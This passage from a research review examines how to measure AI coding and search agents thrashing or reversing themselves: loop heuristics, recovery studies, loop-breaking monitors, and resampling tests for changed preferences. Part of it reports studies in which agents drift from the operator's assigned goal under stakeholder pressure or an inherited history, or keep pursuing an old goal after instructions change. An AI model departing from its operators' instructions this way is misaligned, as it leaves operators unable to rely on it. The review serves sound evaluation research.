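- Tool oscillation: at least two cycles in which the agent reads a file, writes to it and reads it again, where the write failed or a later write replaced it.
- Phase oscillation: at least three switches between the same two phases of work, such as editing and testing, within six actions.

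Phase oscillation is the least reliable of these because GPT-5.4 has to label the phase of each step. The other rules use only the recorded actions and their results.

The table shows the percentage of runs that contained each pattern. Easy tasks would take a human developer less than 15 minutes, medium tasks up to an hour, and hard tasks longer.

| Pattern | Easy | Medium | Hard | Failed | Resolved |
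|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | 34.2 | 49.5 | 67.6 | 56.1 | 41.1 |
| Re-read churn | 25.5 | 43.0 | 51.6 | 44.7 | 34.0 |
| Redundant search | 7.7 | 11.4 | 12.9 | 11.4 | 9.6 |
| Tool oscillation | 3.4 | 6.7 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Phase oscillation | 19.7 | 27.0 | 37.8 | 29.6 | 23.4 |

All five patterns were more common in failed runs, but none is a strong warning sign. Agents resolved 1,815 of the 2,500 runs, so the percentages for tool oscillation correspond to about 91 resolved runs and 60 failed ones. A run with tool oscillation therefore still had a 60 percent chance of success, compared with 73 percent for all runs. For search loops, the chance was 66 percent. (Models in the WikiRace games also won some of the games in which they looped.)

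In the twelve-step run, only the rule for phase oscillation would probably fire. The agent edits at step 3, tests at step 4, edits at steps 5 and 6, tests at step 7 and edits at step 8, which makes four switches in six actions. But most programmers alternate between editing and testing. The agent reads the file only twice, which is too few times to trigger the rules for re-read churn or tool oscillation.

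### Hard tasks

Every pattern in the table becomes more common as tasks get harder, and agents also fail hard tasks more often. The patterns would therefore be more common in failed runs even if they had no effect on the outcome.

The last two columns show how large this effect could be. They give the number of runs that would contain tool oscillation if it were equally common in resolved and failed runs at each level of difficulty.

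| Difficulty | Rate of tool oscillation | Resolved runs | Failed runs | Expected among resolved | Expected among failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.4% | 821 | 149 | 28 | 5 |
| Medium | 6.7% | 905 | 400 | 61 | 27 |
| Hard | 13.8% | 89 | 136 | 12 | 19 |
| All | 6.0% | 1,815 | 685 | 101 (5.6%) | 51 (7.4%) |

Difficulty alone would produce a gap of 1.8 percentage points between resolved and failed runs. The actual gap is 3.8 points, so difficulty could account for about half of it. By the same calculation, difficulty could account for 6.3 points of the 15.0-point gap in search loops and 5.4 points of the 10.7-point gap in re-read churn.

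These figures could be too low, because three levels of difficulty are a coarse measure. A bug that takes 70 minutes to fix and one that takes two days both count as hard. The figures could also be too high, because a hard task may fail partly by making the agent thrash. The calculation would then count some of the harm from thrashing as an effect of difficulty.

Comparing runs on the same task avoids much of this problem. Shu and colleagues matched the actions of failed runs with those of a resolved run on the same task in another setting. One of their measures, edit stability, covers rapid rewrites and repeated failed actions. For GPT-5.4 in Codex and OpenCode, 37.6 percent of the failed runs differed noticeably from the resolved run in edit stability. The figure was 31.4 percent in a broader comparison of the same two scaffolds that was not limited to failed runs. For Opus 4.6 in Claude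 Code and OpenCode, the figures were 15.4 and 13.2 percent. Unstable editing therefore did little to distinguish failed runs once the task was the same. The measure is also somewhat fragile, since using a different resolved run as the reference changed the rating in 22.1 percent of cases.

The patterns don't all predict failure on other tasks either. Shu and colleagues applied the same rules to 1,330 runs on Python tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The number they report for each pattern matches an odds ratio, the odds of the pattern in resolved runs divided by its odds in failed runs. A value below 1 means that the pattern is more common in failed runs. For search loops, the value was 0.55 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.64 on Pro. For tool oscillation, it was 0.55 on Verified and 1.34 on Pro, so on Pro the pattern was more common in resolved runs. But only about 64 of the Pro runs contained tool oscillation,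 too few to distinguish 1.34 from 1. The result casts doubt on whether tool oscillation predicts failure in general, but doesn't suggest that it helps.

### The scaffold

The same model can look much more erratic in one scaffold than in another. In Shu and colleagues' runs on SWE-bench Verified, a median of 10 percent of GPT-5.4's actions failed or were later overwritten in Codex, compared with 20 percent in OpenCode. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.6 solved similar shares of tasks in Claude Code and OpenCode, but re-read churn appeared in 16.9 percent of its runs in Claude Code and 43.6 percent in OpenCode. These differences reflect the scaffold rather than the model's preferences.

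A pattern's relationship to success can vary too. In May 2026, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, analysed 64,380 runs on SWE-bench Verified from 126 configurations, each a particular model in a particular scaffold. For each configuration, they measured whether successful runs had less of a given behaviour than failed ones. If we pick one resolved and one failed run at random, their measure is

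r = P(the resolved run has less) − P(the resolved run has more)

It is 1 if every resolved run has less of the behaviour than every failed run, −1 if every resolved run has more, and 0 if there is no tendency either way. The table covers the 119 configurations with enough resolved and failed runs. Some showed no tendency, so the rows don't add up to 119.

| Behaviour | Configurations where less goes with success | Configurations where more goes with success | Average r |
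|---|---|---|---|
| Revisit rate | 113 | 3 | 0.26 |
| Backtrack rate | 102 | 8 | 0.15 |
| Repetition rate | 86 | 15 | 0.07 |
| Error rate | 47 | 48 | 0.01 |
| Share of actions that run tests | 29 | 55 | −0.04 |

The meaning of a high error rate varies between scaffolds. Ma and colleagues suggest that errors may be a sign of persistent repair in a scaffold built around short edit-and-test cycles, but may show that the agent is lost in one that encourages long exploration. The three behaviours closest to thrashing are much more consistent and mostly go with failure, but the effects are small. An average r of 0.26 means that the resolved run has the lower revisit rate in about 63 percent of pairs, and an r of 0.07 means about 53 percent.

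Ma and colleagues label each step with its type of action, whether the previous step produced an error, and which third of the run it falls in. They count a revisit when two consecutive labels have already appeared together in the same order, and backtracking when a pair of labels matches the pair two positions earlier. Neither measure counts returns to an earlier version of a file. The twelve-step run scores zero on both because no pair of labels recurs, even though the file returns to an earlier version three times.

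Run length probably explains some of the association with failure. With at most 36 labels, a long run is bound to repeat more pairs than a short one. Shorter runs were also associated with success in 111 configurations. Ma and colleagues treat revisits, backtracking and length as aspects of one quality, trajectory complexity.

The scaffold accounts for 64 percent of the variation between configurations in how strongly run length predicts the outcome, and 51 percent of the variation in how strongly revisits predict it. The model family accounts for 10 and 20 percent, respectively. The scaffold percentages overstate its effect because there are 43 scaffolds and only 119 configurations. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the scaffold labels at random, the labels still accounted for 33 percent of the variation on average.

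For error rate, the real labels did no better than shuffled ones, so the even split remains unexplained. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that task difficulty could have caused the split, because each configuration solves a different set of tasks. Many of the runs come from old models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current models may show a different split.

### Did the step produce new evidence?

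A researcher can ask what each step added, rather than relate a count to the outcome of the whole run. Judging each step is easiest for agents that search for documents, because people can decide beforehand which documents are relevant.

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (August 2026) tested six agents on 830 difficult questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. They divided each run into episodes, each consisting of one search and any documents the agent opened before the next search. Let Rₖ be the relevant documents that turned up in episode k, and Cₖ₋₁ those that turned up in any earlier episode. There are three kinds of episode.

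- Productive: Rₖ contains at least one document that is not in Cₖ₋₁.
- Redundant: Rₖ contains relevant documents, but all of them are already in Cₖ₋₁.
- Unproductive: Rₖ is empty.

Depending on the agent, between 77.5 and 93.6 percent of episodes added no new evidence, so a single unproductive episode is normal, even for the best agents. But after their last productive episode, agents continued 3.0 to 6.1 times as long in runs that ended with a wrong answer as in runs that ended with a right one. Agents found most of their evidence early, and in the failed runs they kept searching without finding what was still missing.

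An agent can change its approach often and still do well. Liu and Zhu counted a search as a repeat if it shared nearly all its words with the previous one, and as a pivot if it shared few of them. Kimi K2.6 pivoted on 70 percent of its moves, more than any other agent, and answered 69.2 percent of the questions correctly. The weakest agent, gpt-oss-120b, pivoted on 47 percent of its moves and answered 38.0 percent correctly. It also repeated its previous search on 5.0 percent of its moves, while no other agent exceeded 1.5 percent after they excluded malformed calls.

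The same strategy can look like thrashing or like a systematic search, depending on how it turns out. On one question, Kimi K2.6 guessed a series of unrelated answers, pivoted 54 times and used up its budget without finding the person it had to identify. On another, it had to name a state bird from clues about the state. It tried one state and capital after another, checked each against the clues, and reached Idaho and the mountain bluebird after 37 searches.

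Liu and Zhu also compared different agents on the same question, which holds its difficulty fixed. On 366 questions, only some agents found a document containing the answer. Those agents answered correctly 73.8 percent of the time, and the others 2.2 percent. Agents that repeated searches were less likely to find such a document, but once Liu and Zhu accounted for what the agent had found, repeats no longer predicted a wrong answer. Pivots made no difference either way. The correct agents also made 14 fewer searches on average, but this doesn't mean that searching less would have helped the others. An agent that hasn't found the answer has a good reason to keep looking, so Liu and Zhu describe much of the long tail as rational.

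Their criterion is too strict in one respect, because it may count a search as unproductive if the search rules out a wrong answer but turns up no relevant document. Kimi K2.6 learned something useful when it checked Texas and found that it didn't fit the clues. Much of debugging also consists of ruling things out, so a version of the criterion for coding would have to count a failed test as new evidence if the agent had not yet run that test on that version of the code.

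### How the agent responds to an error

Another way to distinguish recovery from thrashing is to look at what follows an error. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, July 2026) examined 1,794 runs on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for the errors, and human annotators checked and finalised them.

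In 71 percent of the 610 successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error, so some undoing and retrying is typical of success. Successful and failed runs differed in how the agents handled their errors.

| | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Had a visible sign of an error | 74% | 72% |
| Responded to such a sign while recovery was still possible | 92% | 37% |
| Median length of a recovery attempt | 5 steps | 12 steps |

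The gap between 92 and 37 percent partly reflects how the study defines its terms. In each failed run, the annotators marked the error that decided the outcome and the point after which the agent never recovered. The median distance between the two was one step. Agents in failed runs therefore often had very little time to make a response that counted, while agents in successful runs had the whole run.

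The recovery times have a similar problem. A successful attempt ends when it works, but a failed one continues until the agent gives up or runs out of steps. Zhao and colleagues recommend that agents stop repairing once an attempt has lasted much longer than a typical successful one. The limit would have to be well above five steps, because half of the successful recoveries took at least that long.

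Changing approach is not enough for recovery if the agent has misunderstood the problem. In 15 percent of the failed runs, the agent mainly repeated the same approach after the point of no return, and these runs accounted for 29 percent of all steps after that point. In another 24 percent, the agent detected that something was wrong and tried various repairs, but aimed them at the wrong cause. These runs accounted for 39 percent of the steps. A detector that looks only for repeats could miss this second behaviour, which took more steps than the first.

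Some failed runs show few signs of trouble. In one, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message. The agent built the whole site in the wrong folder and got its first error at step 23. A count of repeats or reversals would probably not have revealed a problem before then.

A doomed run is also hard to recognise while it is still going. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginnings of 600 runs and had it judge whether each had already passed the point of no return. Its positive answers were right 82 percent of the time, but it caught at most 28.8 percent of the runs that had passed that point. It did best when it also had the task's requirements, without which many mistakes look like ordinary work.

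Long, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClawBench*, score responses to errors automatically on 134 tasks for personal assistants, such as handling email and booking flights. After an error, the agent can retry the same call, retry it with changes, switch to another tool or give up. They define recovery quality as

(modified retries + switches to another tool) / errors

Across 17 models, recovery quality had a correlation of 0.36 with the average score, which could be due to chance with so few models. Loop intensity, the longest unbroken series of calls to one tool divided by the total number of calls, had a correlation of −0.58 with the average score.

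Recovery quality rewards any change, sensible or not. If each failed test counts as an error, an agent that applied, tested and removed fix 1 a hundred times would get a perfect score, because it always follows the failed test with a call to a different tool.

### A sensitive rule, then a judgement

Detecting repetition takes little compute, but judging whether an agent is making progress requires some understanding of the task. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, November 2026) uses a separate stage for each, in a system that controls small models operating a desktop computer.

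1. A rule compares the action the agent proposes with its recent actions. It flags, for example, a third click near the same point, a third identical key press within six actions, or a short cycle of actions that repeats. The rule is deliberately sensitive and will flag some harmless repeats.
2. If the rule fires, the same model looks at the screen and the recent trajectory and judges whether the action would continue a loop without progress. The prompt leaves out the rule's evidence so as not to bias the judgement.

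If the model confirms the loop, the scaffold samples four possible actions, removes those that match the loop and carries out one of the others. If nothing usable remains, it carries out the agent's original action.

This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, from 32.8 to 34.8 percent. When Lee and Choi made the rule fire at the second occurrence of an action instead of the third, the rate fell to 33.0 percent. They suggest the stricter setting interrupted legitimate repeats. The drop of 1.8 points is larger than the standard deviation between trials in either setting (1.3 and 1.0), though the stricter setting had only three trials. If they are right, the second stage did not filter out enough false alarms.

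Confirmed loops were a worse sign than most of the simple counts. Qwen3-VL-30B completed 18 percent of the tasks in which the system confirmed a loop (34 of 192), compared with about 39 percent of all tasks. Task difficulty again explains part of this gap, since agents are more likely to get stuck on hard tasks.

Telling a model that it is in a loop is often not enough to get it out. In a separate experiment, Lee and Choi intervened only by adding a note to the model's input, with a description of the loop and an instruction to change its approach. Qwen3-VL-30B still repeated exactly the same action in 61.5 percent of cases.

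The twelve-step run shows why a rule for repetition needs the second stage. If the rule treated the test command like a key press, it would flag step 7, the third test run within six actions, even though this is the agent's first test of fix 2. It would not flag step 11, where the agent tests code it has already tested, because only one of the previous five actions was a test run. A judge that could see the edits should allow step 7, but it would never assess step 11.

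### The twelve-step run without its test results

The reversals at steps 5 and 8 are reasonable by the criterion of new evidence, because each follows a new test result. Steps 9 to 11 produce no new evidence, although step 10 acts on what the agent learned at step 7.

Now suppose that the test command had crashed at steps 4 and 7 and returned nothing, while the agent took exactly the same actions.

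| Step | With the test results | Without the results of steps 4 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5: remove fix 1 | Follows the failure of test 7 | No new evidence against fix 1 |
| 8: remove fix 2 | Follows the failure of test 3 | No new evidence against fix 2 |
| 9: read the file | Text already known | Text already known |
| 10: reapply fix 1 | Follows the failure of fix 2 | No new evidence for fix 1 |
| 11: run the tests | Result already known | First evidence that fix 1 makes test 7 fail |

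The agent now applies and discards two fixes without learning whether either works, then returns to the first. This looks much more like thrashing. Step 11 is now the most useful step, though it was the most wasteful in the original run.

The counts hardly change. The run still has three state returns, three exact reversals and 54 changed lines. The number of steps that repeat both an earlier action and its observation falls from four to three, because the result at step 11 is now new.

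Even this version of the run does not prove that the agent's preferences changed. The lack of test results makes it less likely that the agent was responding to evidence, but most other explanations for a return, such as forgetting and chance, remain. The agent could also have found a flaw in fix 1 by thinking about it without running anything, and its written reasoning might then mention the flaw.

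The original reading is still correct if the agent saw the results and only the researcher's copy of the log lacks them. Many logs shorten or omit the output of commands, and a researcher working from such a log could not tell whether the agent saw the results.

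## Which tests could isolate a change of preference?

To find out why an agent reversed itself, a researcher has to restart it from a point in the run, change one thing, and see whether its choice changes. A finished log isn't enough, because it records only the choice the agent made at each step, not what it would have chosen under other conditions.

A model's weights normally stay the same throughout a run, so the probability of each action depends only on the model's input. If the agent in the twelve-step run was more likely to choose fix 1 at step 10 than at step 6, some difference between the two inputs must have caused this. The agent's preferences were unstable only if that difference gave it no reason to choose differently.

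Reading logs closely is a poor substitute for this kind of experiment. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) had four OpenAI models mark the first mistake in 47 failed coding runs by Qwen3.6-27B. They then restarted the agent many times from points along each run and measured how often it succeeded. For 66 percent of the marked steps, the chance of success did not fall at that step. Only 7 of the 162 marks were on the step with the largest drop. A human annotator did little better, with no drop at five of the ten marks that the researchers tested. A change of preference is probably harder to see in a log than a mistake.

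### What to hold fixed

The experiment has to control four things: the state of the environment, sampling noise, the agent's memory and its information.

Shen and colleagues restore the state by rerunning the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment. After each command, they compare the output, the return code and the list of changed files with the original, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps. This worked for 70 of 94 runs (74 percent). *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that if an agent uses a live database, a clock or an outside service, repeating the run is a different experiment unless the researcher freezes or replays those inputs. Checkpoints can also be incomplete. The ones in *RippleCP* (2026), a study of coding agents, contain the files and the transcript but not the running processes.

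Sampling noise requires many repetitions. *RippleCP* compares pairs of runs that start from the same point, and the difference within a pair can change sign from one repetition to the next because the researchers can't control the random seeds. A formula from Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, shows how much reversal to expect from noise. If an agent chooses fix 1 with probability p at one point and q at another, the chance that two independent choices disagree is

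p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = (q − p)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right comes from a change in the probability, and the other two come from randomness at each point. An agent with p = q = 0.5 reverses itself half the time, although nothing about it has changed. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the chance of disagreement is 0.82, of which 0.64 comes from the change. A single reversal in a log looks the same whether or not the probability changed.

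For models with public weights, a researcher can sometimes read the probability directly. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, ask a model to choose between labelled options with a single token. If the model gives option i the score uᵢ, and τ is the temperature, the probability of choosing it is

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ)

This has the same form as a standard economic model in which a person's choice depends on a fixed utility plus random noise, with τ setting the amount of noise. Suppose one of two options scores a point higher. At τ = 1, the model chooses it 73 percent of the time, and two separate choices disagree 39 percent of the time. With the same scores at τ = 0.5, those figures are 88 percent and 21 percent. However, an edit to a file takes many tokens, so for coding agents the researcher usually has to sample the whole action.

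A researcher can test for forgetting by restoring the missing record, as *DeLoop* did when it compared an agent's next action with and without its latest call in the history. To test for learning, a researcher can move a piece of evidence to a different point in the run. In the twelve-step run, the file is at version A after both step 5 and step 9, but the agent applies fix 2 the first time and fix 1 the second. A researcher could restart the agent after step 5 with a note that fix 2 leaves test 3 failing. If the agent then goes straight back to fix 1, that evidence is enough to explain the reversal.

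### Variation between runs

Resampling also underlies the best-known measure of incoherence in language models. *The Hot Mess of AI*, from early 2026, estimates the two parts of a model's error from at least 30 runs on the same task:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much individual results differ from that average. Summed over all tasks, error-incoherence is then

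Error-incoherence = Σ Variance / Σ Error

For coding tasks, the result of a run is a list of ones and zeros showing which tests the patch passes, and the target is all ones. Suppose only tests 3 and 7 count. Version B passes test 3 and fails test 7, and version C does the opposite, so each has an error of 0.5.

| What the agent does | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes through all twelve steps in every run and submits B each time | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
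| Applies one fix and keeps it, submitting B in half of its runs and C in the other half | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Error-incoherence therefore can't detect self-undoing, but it shows how much the outcome depends on chance. A researcher needs to know that before drawing any conclusion from a single reversal.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models in the summer of 2025. Errors were more incoherent on tasks where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, so the study also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was more incoherent, although its accuracy was about the same. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most cases, so length itself may not be the cause, and an attempt may instead run long because it has already gone off course.

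Results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an optimization algorithm step by step. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which the researchers interpret as models learning the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

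*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critical essay, argues that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. It also objects to using a ratio, because a model that is almost never wrong can score close to 1 if its few errors are random, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores 0. A reply on behalf of the research team conceded that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The reply distinguished this from consistency among the errors within one transcript, which the study did not measure. Consistency within a transcript is closer to the question of self-undoing.

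### The hidden-target game

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) describes an attempt to observe a goal changing within a single conversation. A model receives ten numbers, or ten entities such as animals, secretly picks one, and answers yes-or-no questions from a second model that tries to guess it. After every turn, the researchers copy the conversation and ask the first model in the copy which target it picked, so the question never enters the original conversation. The drift rate is the number of times the reported target changes, divided by the number of turns.

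| Model | Drift rate, numbers | Drift rate, entities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71% | 33% |

The paper's introduction gives a range of 16.77 to over 50 percent of turns, which is narrower than the range in its results. Nearly every conversation contained at least one change. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, so sampling noise is not the main cause of the changes.

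Forgetting, or something close to it, is enough to explain the changes of target. The model never writes its choice into the conversation, so it cannot recover that choice from the text in later turns. It may never have made a choice at all, since it can name a target that fits its earlier answers when asked. GPT-4o's behaviour is consistent with this: it changed its number in 43 percent of turns but never contradicted its earlier answers. Luo and colleagues report that the targets shift unless the model has its chosen target in its input, so restoring that record removes the apparent change of goal.

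Training can stabilize the reported target without making the model more consistent overall. Training Qwen2.5-14B with a penalty for changes in the probabilities of the ten targets reduced its drift rate from 37 to 14 percent, but the model still contradicted itself in every conversation.

### Inheriting another model's goal

An agent can also drift from a goal that stays in its input. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, published in March 2026, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) tells the agent to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders urge it to favour companies with low emissions. Drift is

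GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned) / total budget

where "aligned" is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal and "misaligned" is the money in stocks that serve the other. If 60 percent of the budget is in aligned stocks and 40 percent in misaligned ones, GD is 0.4.

GPT-4o-mini drifted under this pressure, while the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning, generally moved further from the assigned goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

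Forgetting is an unlikely explanation because the goal was in the system prompt throughout. Role-following is a better one, since the history presents GPT-4o-mini's decisions as the agent's own, and a model that continues the pattern will act like an investor who cares about emissions. An earlier study in the same environment identified pattern-matching as the main cause of drift. But an agent might also take the history as evidence of what its employer now accepts, in which case it has formed a new belief, which may be right or wrong.

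In a takeover, the new model inherits a portfolio as well as a transcript, and it has to sell the old holdings to bring GD back to 0. GPT-5-mini failed to recover fully when the system prompt did not explicitly tell it to use its whole budget, including stocks it already held. It recovered consistently with that instruction, so some of the drift came from misunderstanding the task. Testing one handover with the portfolio but no transcript, and another with the transcript and a neutral portfolio, would separate the effect of the portfolio from that of the transcript.

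In a further test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 steps and left the agent's own history in place. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit. These agents would score as very stable on a count of reversals, even though they were no longer following their instructions.

These effects don't carry over well to other settings. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank patients, most models recovered from GPT-4o-mini's drift.

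### Switching in repeated games

Lorè and colleagues (September 2026) come closest to measuring thrashing between two options. Pairs of small open models played ten rounds of simple games in which each player chose A or B. The switch rate, which is the share of rounds after the first in which a player changed its action, averaged 63.8 percent when the players could not communicate and 18.9 percent when each sent the other a short, non-binding message before every round.

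Qwen2.5-7B switched 94.4 percent of the time without messages, and most of its players alternated between A and B in every round. Independent random choice can't produce a rate that high, because a player that chooses A with a fixed probability p switches with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half.

In one of the games, Harmony, A is always the better choice, and each player gets 5 points if both choose A and none if both choose B. In 591 of 600 Qwen pairs, both players alternated between A and B throughout, and in most of these pairs they did so in step. Each player in such a pair averages 2.5 points per round instead of the 5 they would get if both always chose A. Copying the other player's last move can't explain alternating in step, because two copiers that start with the same action never switch.

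Each prompt listed the earlier actions and payoffs, so the players still had that information. Role-following may explain part of the variation, since switching depended on whether the prompt described the game as, for example, a business or a social situation. The researchers suggest that the models may also tend to avoid the action they produced last. This would be a habit of text generation and little evidence of what the models value. Testing it would require changing how the prompt presents the earlier rounds, which the researchers did not do.

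Along fixed histories, a message from the partner lowered Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 percentage points. Under the formula for disagreement between two choices, 8.7 of those points came from less randomness in each choice and 4.2 from smaller changes in probability between rounds. Irrelevant text lowered expected switching by 7.4 points, nearly all through less randomness. More than half of the message's immediate effect could therefore come from having extra text in the prompt, whatever its content.

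Alternation can also be confident. When the researchers removed one component of Qwen's internal activity during play with messages, its switch rate rose from 6 to 70 percent, but the entropy of its choices stayed low. The model was nearly certain of A in one round and of B in another. (They did not remove a random component for comparison, so the effect may not be specific to the one they chose.)

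### Agents that state a problem and ignore it

An agent's written reasoning could provide more direct evidence of conflict. *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, June 2026) defines a pattern in which an agent explicitly acknowledges a conflict, then acts as if the conflict were settled without resolving it. In the paper's main example, an agent has to recover a network of causes in which node U has no parents. Its algorithm returns two arrows pointing into U. The agent writes that this contradicts the constraint, then reverses the two arrows without asking what went wrong.

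An agent counts as resolving a conflict if it gathers more information, argues for one side, revises the plan, or openly chooses an uncertain option as the best one available. In the twelve-step run, the agent would resolve the conflict if it wrote a note at step 10 defending fix 1 as the better of two imperfect fixes. If it instead wrote that fix 1 breaks test 7, then reapplied and submitted that fix without further comment, the run would fit the definition.

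Pandya and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for the pattern in 44 command-line runs by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Of the 16 runs it flagged, 15 failed (94 percent), as did 13 of the other 28 (46 percent). In 43 runs by Gemma4-31B, 75 percent of the flagged runs and 55 percent of the others failed, a difference that was not statistically significant.

These figures measure how well a flag predicts failure, and the paper makes no claim about how accurately the judge identifies the pattern. Counting words such as "but", "however" and "wait" predicted failure almost as well. Of the 16 runs with the most such words, 14 failed. Among runs with very little written reasoning, the flagged ones failed less often than the others. The flags also come late, typically after more than 80 percent of the run.

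Even a correct flag is weak evidence of a changed preference. The agent usually ignores the problem soon after acknowledging it, so its preference may have stayed the same and it may not have found a better action. Its written reasoning may also have had little influence on what it did. Deleting the acknowledgement and resampling the next action would test this.

### Choice-consistency tests

Researchers can also test a model's preferences outside any run by asking it to make many choices and checking whether one ranking fits them all. The results depend heavily on the subject and on how the researcher presents the options.

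In July 2026, Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models choices between investments with different returns and risks. The models' rankings were almost perfectly consistent. However, reordering the options, or adding a third that was worse in every respect, could change how strongly a model favoured one of them. These changes mattered mostly when two options were nearly equal, as two imperfect fixes for a bug may often be.

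Moral choices were much less consistent. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026), Wasson, Song and colleagues asked five models which of two violations was worse, such as harming someone or betraying a group. They tested 60 sets of choices. In 60 percent of the sets, a single ranking matched the model's more probable answer to every question. Only 13 percent met a stricter standard, which required the model to give each of those answers a probability of at least 90 percent. GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the stricter standard in 6 of its 12 sets.

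When Wasson and colleagues swapped the order of the two options in each question, the ranking or the pattern of violations changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. Averaging hid this instability. After they averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and for three of them it matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. A log of a coding run has a similar weakness, because an agent always meets its options in one order. (The researchers read each model's first token with reasoning turned off, and a model that reasons first might answer differently.)

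Assigning a role can also make a model's choices less consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews an experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods and averaged more than 0.997 on Afriat's efficiency index, where 1 is perfect consistency. In other research it cites, telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices substantially less consistent. Andrews recommends fixing the role within each set of questions, since there is no reason to expect different roles to produce the same choices.

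Inconsistent beliefs can look like inconsistent preferences. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found that models' probability forecasts contradict each other enough for a bettor to make a guaranteed profit, and that irrelevant details can increase this profit tenfold. An agent that gives different estimates of whether a fix will work might therefore switch fixes while always wanting the same result.

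Evidence from people suggests that a consistency score from one kind of test may not predict consistency elsewhere. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the supermarket purchases of 1,055 shoppers with the same people's choices in an investment experiment and found no correlation between the consistency scores. Among another 302 shoppers, scores on three experimental tasks about risk, sharing and food were moderately correlated. Supermarket choices were noisier and depended on things like the season and discounts. Similar studies of language models are scarce, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that their results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. A model's consistency about investments is therefore a poor guide to its consistency about code.

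### Classifying one reversal

The tests above could be combined into a procedure for examining a single reversal, though nobody seems to have tried it as a whole. The researcher picks two points in a run where the agent faced the same options and chose differently, then checks the explanations other than a change of preference for a return to an earlier state.

| Test | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
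| 1. Replay the run to both points and compare files, databases and running processes. | If they differ in a way that matters, the state had changed. |
| 2. Resample the choice at least 30 times at each point. | If the rates are about the same, the reversal was chance. |
| 3. Restore anything that the scaffold had deleted or summarised by the later point. | If the gap between the rates closes, the agent had forgotten. |
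| 4. Add the later evidence to the earlier point, and remove it from the later one. | If the gap closes, the agent had learned something. |
| 5. Ask the agent at each point to predict the result of each option, and correct any mistakes. | If the gap closes, the agent had a false or inconsistent belief. |
| 6. Remove instructions about how to do the work, attribute the earlier actions to another agent, and swap the order of the options. | If the gap closes, the cause was a rule, a role or the presentation. |

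A gap that remains after all six tests may reflect a change of preference. The evidence is stronger if the gap also appears on other tasks and with other wordings.

Suppose a researcher applies this test to the twelve-step run and finds that the agent chooses fix 1 in 10 percent of samples after step 5 and 80 percent after step 9. The files are the same, the agent has its full record, and the gap is too large to be chance. The researcher then adds the failure of fix 2 to the record as it stood after step 5, and the agent chooses fix 1 in 75 percent of samples, so evidence of that failure explains nearly all of the reversal. If the rate had stayed at 10 percent, the researcher would have gone on to the remaining tests.

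The procedure takes relatively little compute because most of the tests need only the agent's next action. Taking 32 samples under each of six conditions at two points requires 384 actions. Shen and colleagues were measuring success, so they needed an average of 331 continuations per run, many of them dozens of steps long.

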